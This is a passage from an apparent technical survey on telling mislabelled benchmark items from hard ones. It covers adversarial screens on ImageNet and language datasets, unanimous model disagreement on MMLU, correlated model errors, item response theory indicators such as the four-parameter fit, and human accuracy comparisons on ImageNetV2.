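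The curve fails when models can choose from only some of the classes. ImageNet-A limits them to 200 of the 1,000, and only 2.3% of the photographs in those classes survive its screen. The curve predicts that 60.4% of the survivors have wrong labels, but only 24.1% do. When Guo let the model choose from all 1,000 classes, 6.9% survived, and 28% of those had wrong labels. With fewer classes to choose from, a model makes fewer mistakes on both correctly and wrongly labelled photographs. Fewer photographs therefore survive, but the screen doesn't separate correct labels from wrong ones any better.

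On CIFAR-10, the curve errs in the other direction and predicts too few label errors. Only 0.8% of the labels there disagree with the most common human answer. The strictest screens built from the most accurate group of models each kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these were mislabelled. The best of these models misclassifies only 0.8% of the test images, so a screen has very few correctly labelled images to keep. On ImageNet too, the share of wrong labels among a model's mistakes rises, from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate of the 66 models. Screens built with today's models may therefore collect more label errors than those built with older ones.

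Guo's third difficult case is ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt from Flickr photographs. All 66 models failed on 726 of its 10,000 photographs. Human relabelling found wrong labels on 67% of these, while the curve predicted 46%. When two AI models judged the labels instead, the figure was 53%, and the prediction calibrated to AI judgements was 58%. The prediction was therefore too low for the human relabelling and too high for the AI one, but both relabellings found wrong labels on more than half of these photographs.

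### Screened datasets that people checked afterwards

A published benchmark may have fewer wrong labels than its screen let through, because its makers can inspect the questions that passed. For ImageNet-Hard, this check removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. Half of the remaining images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of these still have no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers.

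Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) checked ImageNet-A much more thoroughly, as they describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and removed those that either of two ResNet-50 networks recognised. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear photographs that showed only one class. For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. Removing the recognised ones left 8,925, a program narrowed these to 1,452 on which the networks made varied mistakes, and the students selected 80.

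To check the result, one annotator judged 200 ImageNet-A photographs for Guo without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The estimate is loose because the other 60 were undecided. The share of wrong labels among all 200 would be 7% if those 60 labels were all correct and 37% if they were all wrong.

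Later scores are better evidence that most of these photographs were hard. In 2019, the network DenseNet-121 got about 2% of ImageNet-A right, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The best of Guo's classifiers scored 91.5% on a sample of 600. If most of the labels had been wrong, a model could have scored that high only by repeating the mistakes.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) provides another counterexample, AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures. People wrote questions that fooled a model, then two other annotators judged whether the model's answer was correct and whether the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer the question. A third annotator settled disagreements, and a question stayed in the dataset only if at least two people considered it valid.

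Guo compared AdVQA with VQA v2, an older dataset of the same kind without such a screen. Each question in both datasets had been answered by ten people, and Guo called an answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. In VQA v2, 19% of all questions have a disputed answer, compared with 66% of the questions that six models all failed. Guo expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but only 10.5% of its questions have one. The validation step is a plausible reason, though Guo proposed it after seeing the result, and the two datasets also differ in their pictures and question writers.

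Checking the labels of questions that most models get wrong also shows how hard the correctly labelled ones are. At least 50 of the 66 models misclassified each of 5,735 ImageNet photographs. Guo tested 36 models that had not been used to select these photographs, and they averaged 22% on them, compared with 79% on all 50,000. Both relabellings confirmed that 444 of the 5,735 show only the labelled class, and on those the 36 models averaged 44%. The verified photographs are therefore much harder than ordinary ones, but not nearly as hard as the 22% suggests. Requiring a single class and agreement between two relabellings probably also selects clearer pictures, so 44% may be too high for all the correctly labelled photographs among the 5,735.

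### Lenient and strict rescoring

Guo tried two ways of correcting the labels in the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, and the best model's results differed greatly between them. If many labels in a screened benchmark are wrong, one might expect scores to rise sharply once they are corrected.

| Scoring rule | Photographs | Original score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accept the original answers and every class found in the photograph | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% | +8.0 points |
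| Strict: accept only the classes found in the photograph | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% | +1.0 point |

Lenient scoring can only raise a model's score, because it adds marks for naming objects that the original label missed and keeps marks for matching a wrong label. Strict scoring removes the marks for matching a wrong label. It also excludes 697 photographs in which the annotators found no ImageNet class, because no answer for them can be right.

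Under strict scoring, the model gained marks on 26% of the photographs it had originally failed, which raised its score by about 9.3 points. It lost marks on 13% of those it had originally passed, which lowered its score by about 8.4 points. The wrong labels had therefore raised the model's original score nearly as much as they had lowered it, and the 95% interval for the net change runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points.

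The accuracy equation allows this when the match rate r is high. About 1,075 of the 4,767 photographs have no correct accepted answer. If all the answers marked wrong were on these photographs, the model matched about 37% of their wrong labels, far more than the 5% in the invented example of datasets X and Y.

These figures also show that a photograph can be both mislabelled and hard. Even if every gained mark came from the 1,075 mislabelled photographs, the model named a correct class on only about 41% of them, compared with at least 72% of the others. The model is often wrong even after a label is corrected. Strict scoring is therefore the better guide to how much of a score gap comes from wrong labels, because lenient scoring counts only the corrections that help the model.

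### Screens in language datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied AFLite, a method for filtering test items, on four language datasets. AFLite uses one language model, the adversary, to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers to predict the labels from these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data. It removes the test items that most classifiers get right and repeats the process until few such items remain.

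Phang and colleagues screened test items with 18 adversaries of different strengths. Almost all models did worse on the items left by stronger adversaries. On MultiNLI, where guessing gets about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before screening, but none scored above 45% after screening with one of the strongest adversaries.

Five crowd workers had judged each of these items in MultiNLI and SNLI. In both datasets, the workers had agreed less about the items that survived a stronger adversary. This fits Guo's finding, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were ambiguous, mislabelled, or hard enough for careless workers to get wrong. Low agreement is weaker evidence than a relabelling, because people can disagree about a hard question that has one correct answer.

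A screened dataset also exaggerates the difficulty for the model that did the screening. When Phang and colleagues tested models derived from the same pretrained model as the adversary, all but the weakest dropped several places in the ranking. Adversarial NLI used RoBERTa-Large as the adversary in its second and third rounds, and RoBERTa-Large scores markedly below chance on them because the writers looked for items it got wrong. If dataset Y was screened with a close relative of the model under test, part of the model's lower score on Y comes from the choice of adversary.

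The ranking of other models also became unstable. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order, and the remaining items are the ones whose labels people dispute most.

### When all the models give the same other answer

Comparing the models' answers can also help distinguish a wrong label from a hard question. Suppose a multiple-choice question is labeled B. If the question is too hard, some models may answer A, some C and some D. If the label is wrong and the correct answer is C, models that know the subject should all answer C.

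When every model misses a medical question, most of them often choose the same alternative to the recorded answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 questions, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer.

According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder checked how often the label is wrong when every model disagrees with it. They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the label. One of these questions was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP.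 The labeled answer is that both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

The label was wrong for 63 of the 69 questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right for 61 of those 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second. Correcting the 61 labels would raise each model's score by 1.1 points.

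An earlier relabelling supports about half of these verdicts. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts review a sample of the test and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. Their corrected version, MMLU-Redux, had already recorded 34 of the 63 wrong labels. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 themselves, so those verdicts depend more on their judgement.

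However, checking only the questions where all models agree on an answer other than the label misses most label errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the labels of 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the original label for only 34 of these. On the other 51 (60%), at least one model matched the wrong label or the models gave different answers.

How much a unanimous answer proves depends on how often models agree on a wrong one. Let w be the share of wrong labels, u₁ the chance that all the models agree on another answer when the label is wrong, and u₀ the same chance when the label is right. Among the items with such an agreement, the share with a wrong label is

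w·u₁/[w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₀].

In Yue and Vance's study, the share of mislabelled questions that every model gets wrong (u₁) is about 40%, or 34 of 85. The share of correctly labelled questions that every model gets wrong (u₀) is only about 0.1%, even if all six unresolved labels are right. With those values and 5% of labels wrong, about 95% of the questions that every model gets wrong would be mislabelled. If u₀ were 10% instead, only about 17% would be.

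Unanimous disagreement with a label is evidence that the label is wrong whenever it is more likely for wrong labels than for correct ones (u₁ > u₀), but that evidence can be weak. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that found independent support for a wrong label in only one. The paper goes too far in saying that unanimous disagreement justifies reviewing a label but is not evidence that the label is wrong.

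Every model can also get a question wrong because information is missing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong labels, both in a high-school exam. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

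### Models share mistakes

Twelve models don't make independent errors, because they learn from overlapping text and can pick up the same false belief or choose the same tempting option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models compared in pairs on MMLU, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% for random choices.

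Models from the same company agreed more often, as expected. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the argument that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Wrong labels inflate these figures, though. If a label is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the method counts them as making the same error. Suppose two strong models are marked wrong on the same 10 questions out of 100, but four of those questions have wrong labels and both models answered them correctly. If the models choose at random among three wrong options on the other six, they will agree on about two of them. They would then agree on six of the ten questions, matching the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, even though they share no misconceptions.

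Label errors cannot explain all of the agreement between models on wrong answers, because weaker models miss far more questions than have faulty labels. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that both missed about 22% of the MMLU questions and gave the same answer on 99.9% of those. No public information connects the two models, but agreement this close suggests they may be nearly the same model under two names.

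Later tests found equally strong agreement. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. After the answers were shuffled to break their link to the questions, the rate was only 26% to 27%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models from two different families, Qwen and Gemma. Both misjudged 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

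*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) separates shared mistakes from label errors more clearly. On its test, models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%, so that model matched the label on at least 6% of the questions where the majority did not. A few of those labels may be wrong, but the model more likely answered correctly where most of the others did not.

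Shared mistakes are most common on questions that are hard for the models. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, models produced eight candidate answers to each question. On three easier datasets, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers disagreed with the label. On MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level questions, 79.0% did. All eight candidates agreed on 29% of the MedXpertQA questions, so they agreed on an answer other than the label for about 23% of the dataset. For wrong labels to explain even half of these cases, at least 11% of the dataset's labels would have to be wrong.

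The same experiment tested a way to tell whether an answer the models agree on is correct. The models were shown retrieved evidence against their shared answer and asked again. They changed between 14.0% and 26.5% of the answers that disagreed with the label, and between 3.3% and 5.5% of those that matched it. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to be wrong, but most of the wrong answers did not change, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

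Letting another model decide has the same weakness. *From Small to Large* used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the 107 medical questions that all twelve models had missed. It judged the recorded answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%). This difference supports using shared failures to find suspect labels, but the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the other models. It may also miss errors that people notice. When Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge the ImageNet-A photographs, both models judged the label wrong for only one of the 14 that the human annotator had rejected.

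## Statistical models of ability and item difficulty

Counting how many models fail an item leaves out which models fail it. An item that mostly weak models fail is probably just hard, but one that strong models fail more often than weak ones is suspect, like the items on which BERT-Large did worse than BERT-Mini. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical methods first used to measure human ability in examinations, uses this difference. It estimates an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every item from one table of right and wrong answers.

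### The four-parameter formula

In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance that the model's answer matches the label is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It is 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3, so a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale, for example by giving abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

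Some items separate weak models from strong ones more sharply than others. A second parameter, the *discrimination* a, controls how steeply the curve rises:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty answers the item correctly 73% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3.

In both versions, a very weak model has almost no chance of success, which is unrealistic for multiple-choice questions. A lower limit c allows for guessing:

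P = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

With four options, c is usually about 0.25. The last parameter is an upper limit d, which statisticians added because able people sometimes make careless mistakes:

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

On a benchmark, d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label. It should be close to 1 if the label is right and close to 0 if the label is wrong, because such a model gives the correct answer instead. When d is lower than c, the curve falls as ability rises.

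According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, most work on language models uses the one- to three-parameter versions, which fix d at 1.

### A hard item and a mislabelled one

The table shows two invented questions with four options each. Both have a = 2 and c = 0.25. The hard question is correctly labelled and has b = 1.5 and d = 1. The mislabelled question has b = 0 and d = 0.

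| Ability of the model | Chance of matching the label, hard item | Chance of matching the label, mislabelled item |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 25% |
| −1 | 26% | 22% |
| 0 | 29% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4% |

A model with ability 2 has σ(2 × 0.5) = 0.73 on the hard item, so P = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 80%. A model with ability 1 has σ(2 × 1) = 0.88 on the mislabelled item, so P = 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.88, or 3%. The weakest models guess on both items. As ability rises, models find the correct answer more often, which raises their score on the hard item and lowers it on the mislabelled one.

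Suppose a researcher fits a curve without the parameter d to the mislabelled item. If a has to be positive, the curve can't fall as ability rises, so the best fit is a flat line at the average success rate of 12.5%. The curve becomes flat when b is far above the ability of the strongest model, which makes the mislabelled item look extremely hard. If a can be negative, the curve can fall, and the negative value is a warning that something is wrong with the item.

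### Early uses on benchmarks

In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) put the items of 29 English-language datasets on one scale. They tested 18 language models, each at five stages of training, which gave 90 sets of answers. SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, QuAIL, MC-TACO and ARC-Challenge had the most difficult items. SNLI and MultiNLI were largely too easy to separate strong models.

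The three-parameter curves had a positive discrimination parameter, a, so wrong labels could make a dataset look harder. The most difficult MC-TACO item asks what time of day the Beatles gave a press conference about a film. The labels mark 6:00 AM as plausible, along with noon and two afternoon times. Rejecting 6:00 AM seems reasonable, but the fit can only treat a model's failure on this item as evidence of difficulty. In NewsQA, all the models failed about 16% of the items. People exactly matched the recorded answers only 46.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for RoBERTa-Large, so part of NewsQA's difficulty probably comes from its labels or strict grading.

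Vania and colleagues also measured how steep each item's curve is at the ability of the best model. A steep curve means a slightly better model should do noticeably better on the item. An item whose curve is flat at the bottom scores low on this measure, whether the item is impossible or mislabelled. The datasets with the most difficult items were not always those with the steepest curves.

In the same year, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used an upper limit to find unsolvable items. They analysed the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, with c set to zero, d free to vary and negative values of a allowed. One question with a low upper limit asks for two types of Turing machine. The recorded answer omits five types, and the format accepts only one continuous stretch of the passage, so a system can't pick out two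 types that appear in different places.

Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, to see whether the parameters reveal faults. Questions with negative discrimination had a much higher rate of errors. The evidence is limited because each group was small and the three judges agreed only modestly (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

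The fit also missed some faults. For a question about a reform attempted after the Nice treaty, the annotator had marked such a long stretch of text that almost no system matched it, yet the question's discrimination was positive and it counted as feasible. If a fault lowers every system's success rate but stronger systems still do somewhat better, the item looks like an ordinary hard one.

### Comparing two upper limits

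Land and Bikel applied the four-parameter formula on a much larger scale. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of these contain factual questions: GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which an item shows two or four responses to a request and the label records which is best. To avoid counting nearly identical models twice, they left out models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's.

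Before fitting, they removed 137 items on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which all the generative models agreed, leaving 19,164 items. Most of the 1,685 were items that every model got right. They inspected by hand the 27 that every model got wrong, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste.

The work had two stages because fitting all the abilities and item parameters at once would involve about 80,000 unknowns, and mislabelled items could distort the ability estimates.

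1. They estimated the abilities from 16,300 items on which models that did well on the rest of the subset also tended to succeed. In this stage they fixed d at 1 and c at the chance level.
2. They held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items separately, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0.

Their indicator is the difference between the two fits,

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the models' actual results. A positive value means that a falling curve fits better than a rising one.

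For the two invented items, suppose equal numbers of models have each of the five abilities. A curve with d = 0 can't rise, so its best fit to the hard item is a flat line at the average of 41%. Its average ℓ is about −0.68, compared with −0.58 for the true curve, so Δℓ is about −0.09. For the mislabelled item, the best fit with d = 1 is a flat line at 12.5%. Its ℓ is −0.38, compared with −0.32 for the falling curve, so Δℓ is about +0.05.

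Ranking items by a freely fitted d works less well. More than 12,000 items had a d above 0.999, so d barely distinguishes between them. The fitting procedure can also stop at a poor solution. For one mislabelled item it gave d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although a falling curve fitted the answers better.

### How well the indicator finds wrong labels

Of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% had a wrong label. This figure leaves out ambiguous items, which Land and Bikel call subjective. Several simpler rankings found wrong labels at nearly the same rate.

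| Ranking | Wrong labels among the top 100 | Wrong labels among the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Δℓ | 98% | 95% |
| Most disagreement with the label among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on a, b, c and d | 93% | 90% |
| Lowest correlation with accuracy on the other items | 98% | 88% |
| Lowest freely fitted d | 95% | 87% |
| Most disagreement with the label among all models | 80% | 73.5% |
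| Lowest a in a two-parameter fit | 95% | 72.5% |

The rate at which the ten strongest models reject the label therefore captures most of the signal. The rate across all models works much worse, because weak models also fail items that are merely hard. The advantage of Δℓ also depends on having many models. With 57 models, 97% of the 100 items it ranked highest had wrong labels. With 15 models the figure was about 85%, the same as for the strongest models' disagreement, and with seven it was 71%, slightly worse than simple disagreement.

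The indicator is a poor way to count all the errors in a dataset. It was positive for 874 items, of which 81%, or about 710, were mislabelled or subjective. Among the other 18,290 items the rate was 3%, or about 550 items. On these figures, the indicator was positive for only a little over half of the faulty items.

All these percentages depend on how Land and Bikel decided which labels were wrong. GPT-5.4 judged most items after reading the reasoning of up to three strong models that supported the label and up to three that supported the main alternative. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the 114 sets hardly changed the ranking, but GPT-5.4 may still make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel read every item with Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except in GPQA Diamond, where they treated all labels as correct because judging them requires expert knowledge. They found that GPT-5.4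 recognised many errors but sometimes accepted a label when the item was subjective.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) tests simpler signals of faulty questions. Benchmarks commonly summarise a model by its average score. If that score contains everything the answers reveal about the model's ability, the Rasch model must hold, and success on any item should correlate positively with the total score and with success on every other item. Human reviewers checked items that broke this rule in nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of them known to be invalid, these correlations found faults more efficiently than measures of how much the models disagreed, but no single signal found every fault.

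Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Suppose a programming test contains one question about a photograph, and the models that program best are poor at interpreting images. Success on that question may correlate negatively with the total score even though the question's label is right. Land and Bikel found that reward models did modestly better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability predicted, and modestly worse on factual questions.

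### Where the wrong labels came from

The most common source of error was a mechanical rule for choosing the label. RM-Bench, one of the preference benchmarks, pairs a good response with a copy that contains a deliberate error. Each comes in concise, detailed and formatted versions. The "hard" items match the concise good response against the formatted faulty one, to test whether models rate style above substance. But the concise response is often too short to be useful. In one item, the user asks how to make escargot, and RM-Bench labels a one-sentence summary as better than a full recipe with quantities and an oven temperature.

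The indicator flagged 15% of the easy chat items in RM-Bench, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones. Worse labels may therefore explain part of the drop in scores on the hard items. How much they explain is debatable, because one could argue that a model which prefers a polished response with a factual error is making exactly the mistake RM-Bench was designed to detect.

Other errors came from older datasets, because benchmark makers often reuse existing questions and assume their labels are correct. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day for 30 days. They eat 240 apples in total, but the label is 150, which would be correct if Nancy ate only one apple a day. The multiple-choice version keeps this label and doesn't include 240 among its options, so no model can give the right answer.

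Copying a problem from one dataset to another can also introduce an error, which later datasets may inherit. A calculus problem in SciBench asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels along its path, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, converted the problem into a question with ten options and labelled 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell good answers from bad ones, took the problem from MMLU-Pro. It compares a response of 198.7 metres with one of 202.7 metres and records the first as correct, though both are wrong.

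Adding options can make a good question ambiguous. In an MMLU question about the most common way a virus kills a cell, the labeled answer is that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruction. MMLU-Pro added options written by a language model, including that rapid replication makes the cell explode, which textbooks also commonly describe.

Errors copied from one dataset to another remain in the copy after the source is corrected. Two datasets that share a source may share its faults, so similar scores on both are weak evidence that their labels are good. One error can also count several times. For example, RM-Bench uses four versions of a problem about the fraction 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) in which the preferred response miscopies the expression but still reaches the right result.

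Some items had no single best answer. In several questions from the multiple-choice version of MATH, two options give the same answer in different notation. Such items were more common further down the ranking, which explains much of the fall in the share of faulty items from 95% in the top 200 to 81% among all flagged items, when subjective items count as faulty.

### Putting whole benchmarks on one scale

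Researchers often have only a benchmark's average scores, not the results on individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory to this case by treating each benchmark as if it were one large item. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

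Such a scale helps compare benchmarks that have been run on different models. If only weak models have been tested on X and only strong ones on Y, the average scores on X and Y can't show which is harder. The formula adjusts for this, provided that enough models have been tested on several benchmarks each. But it lets predicted scores approach 100%, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark limit how high scores can go.

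Such errors distort the estimated difficulty. If a benchmark has α = 1, 18% of its labels are wrong, and models match 5% of the wrong labels, the score is 0.82·σ(C − D) + 0.009. When other benchmarks have already fixed each model's capability C, solving the accuracy equation for D treats every label as right.

| True C − D | Score with correct labels | Score with 18% wrong labels | C − D inferred from that score |
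|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | −0.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 81% | 1.5 |

The benchmark looks 0.3 units too hard if the models' capability equals its true difficulty, and 2.5 units too hard if their capability is far above it. For comparison, the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. In practice, the fit uses one D and one α for all the models, so it spreads the error between D and α and may also underestimate the capability of the strongest models.

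The estimate of D therefore measures apparent difficulty, adjusted for which models took the test. Wrong labels can also change the ranking of models that score near the maximum. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K after Vendrow and colleagues revised the questions.

An item's estimated difficulty can also reflect faults in the item. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit that uses language models to find flaws in multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, questions with at least two writing flaws had an average fitted difficulty of −0.14, compared with −0.37 for the rest. Flawed questions also had a higher average difficulty in the three other datasets that allowed a comparison. Bad writing may have made these questions harder, or difficult questions may be harder to write well.

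A lack of data can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. When scores are near zero, large differences in capability produce only small differences in score, so it is hard to estimate how capable a model must be to score well.

### Items beyond every tested model

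The same lack of data makes some hard items impossible to distinguish from mislabelled ones. Suppose a four-option question has a correct label and a difficulty of 6, while the strongest tested model has an ability of 2. Every model guesses and matches the label about 25% of the time. A flat curve fits these results whether d is 1 or 0, so Δℓ is close to zero and a freely fitted d could take almost any value.

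The problem is worse when a correctly labelled item has a tempting wrong option. Weak models may choose at random, while stronger ones reach that option through plausible but mistaken reasoning. The chance of matching the label could then fall from 25% to nearly zero as ability rises, as it does for the invented mislabelled item, and no calculation based only on these results could tell the two items apart.

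Land and Bikel suspect that this happened in GPQA Diamond, whose writers designed the wrong options to attract people without expert knowledge. The indicator was positive for six of the benchmark's 165 items. In one, the labeled ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars is about 12.6, while the leading alternative among the models is about 3.9. Land and Bikel assumed that every GPQA label was right, so they count all six as false alarms. Some of the six could be real label errors, in which case the indicator did slightly better than they report.

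Testing stronger models can help, as it did with the SWE-Gym programming tasks. If the stronger models start to match the label, the chance of success falls and then rises as ability increases. The four-parameter curve can't represent this pattern because it only rises or only falls. If the stronger models don't match the label either, they may be making the same mistake as the earlier models.

The same problem arises with whole benchmarks. Adding an upper limit to Ho and colleagues' formula would let it fit a plateau in scores, but wouldn't show whether wrong labels or very hard items caused the plateau.

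## Human accuracy and disagreement between annotators

When the strongest models fail an item, more model results may not show whether the item is hard or mislabelled. People can provide separate evidence because they did not learn from the same training data and tend to make different mistakes. In a human comparison, careful people answer items from both datasets, and researchers score their answers by the same rules they use for the models.

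### What a human score can rule out

Suppose models score 90% on dataset X and 75% on dataset Y. If people also score lower on Y, the cause could be harder questions or worse labels, because wrong labels lower human scores too. If people score equally well on both, widespread label errors in Y are unlikely, and the gap probably comes from something that is difficult for models but not for people.

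The accuracy equation also applies to people. Let h be their accuracy on correctly labelled items and r the rate at which they match wrong labels. If h is 97% and r is 5%, wrong labels on 18% of items lower their score by about 17 points, to 80%. If they actually score 95% on Y, at most about 5% of its labels can be wrong, which is a much tighter limit than the 26% allowed by the models' score of 75%.

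This limit holds only if r is low, so people must answer without seeing the labels. Someone who sees the label "malamute" next to a photograph of a husky may accept it. If people accept most wrong labels, r comes close to h and the label errors no longer lower the human score.

Relabelling projects sometimes use the original labels to decide the new ones. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which describes the ReaL labels, had five people judge each proposed class. Identifying animals often requires expert knowledge, so for photographs originally labelled as animals, the project counted the ImageNet label as a sixth vote. This may well have improved the new labels, but it makes them a less independent check on the original ones.

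### Trained people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Noisy selection and photographs with several valid labels explain part of the drop in scores on ImageNetV2. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether people also find the new photographs harder.

Three of the researchers first reviewed every class that any of 72 models had predicted for 40,683 photographs from the two datasets, and marked each prediction correct or incorrect. An answer then counted as correct if it matched any class they had marked correct for that photograph. For example, a photograph of an African elephant with tusks could also be labeled "tusker", a separate ImageNet class.

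After a six-month break, these three trained on 3,000 other ImageNet photographs, along with two colleagues who had never seen the test photographs. They wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart. Each of the five then labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, mixed in random order. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per class, but not the test photographs' labels. Finally, they reviewed all the human answers, mixed with model predictions, to decide which new ones to accept.

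| Solver | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Every model lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but no person lost more than 1 point. With 1,000 photographs per dataset, the standard error of a person's gap is about 1 point. A person's true loss could therefore be a point or two, but is very unlikely to be five.

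The researchers replaced ImageNetV2's original labels with their own lists of accepted classes, so the experiment does not test the original labels. It shows that the gap remaining after this correction comes mostly from photographs that are harder for models but not for trained people. The same reviewers made the lists for both datasets, which was not the case for the lists that Anzaku and colleagues used.

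The contrast between people and models was greatest on everyday objects. All five people scored at least 96% on the object classes in both datasets, while FixRes fell from 95.0% on one dataset to 89.1% on the other. People had more trouble with animals. All five misclassified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

All 72 models missed the same 27 photographs, but at least one person identified 25 of them, so most were possible to identify, though hard for the models. Most of the shared failures in Guo's study had wrong labels, but that study scored the models against ImageNet's original labels. A shared failure is much better evidence of difficulty once people have corrected the labels.

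The five people all co-wrote the paper and decided which answers to accept, so their scores may be somewhat too high. Three of them had seen the photographs and labels during the first review, but memory probably does not explain the result, because persons D and E had not seen them and also lost less than a point.

### Viewing time as a measure of difficulty

If people score close to 100% on two datasets, their scores can't show which has the harder items. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) made the task more sensitive to difficulty by limiting how long people could look at each image.

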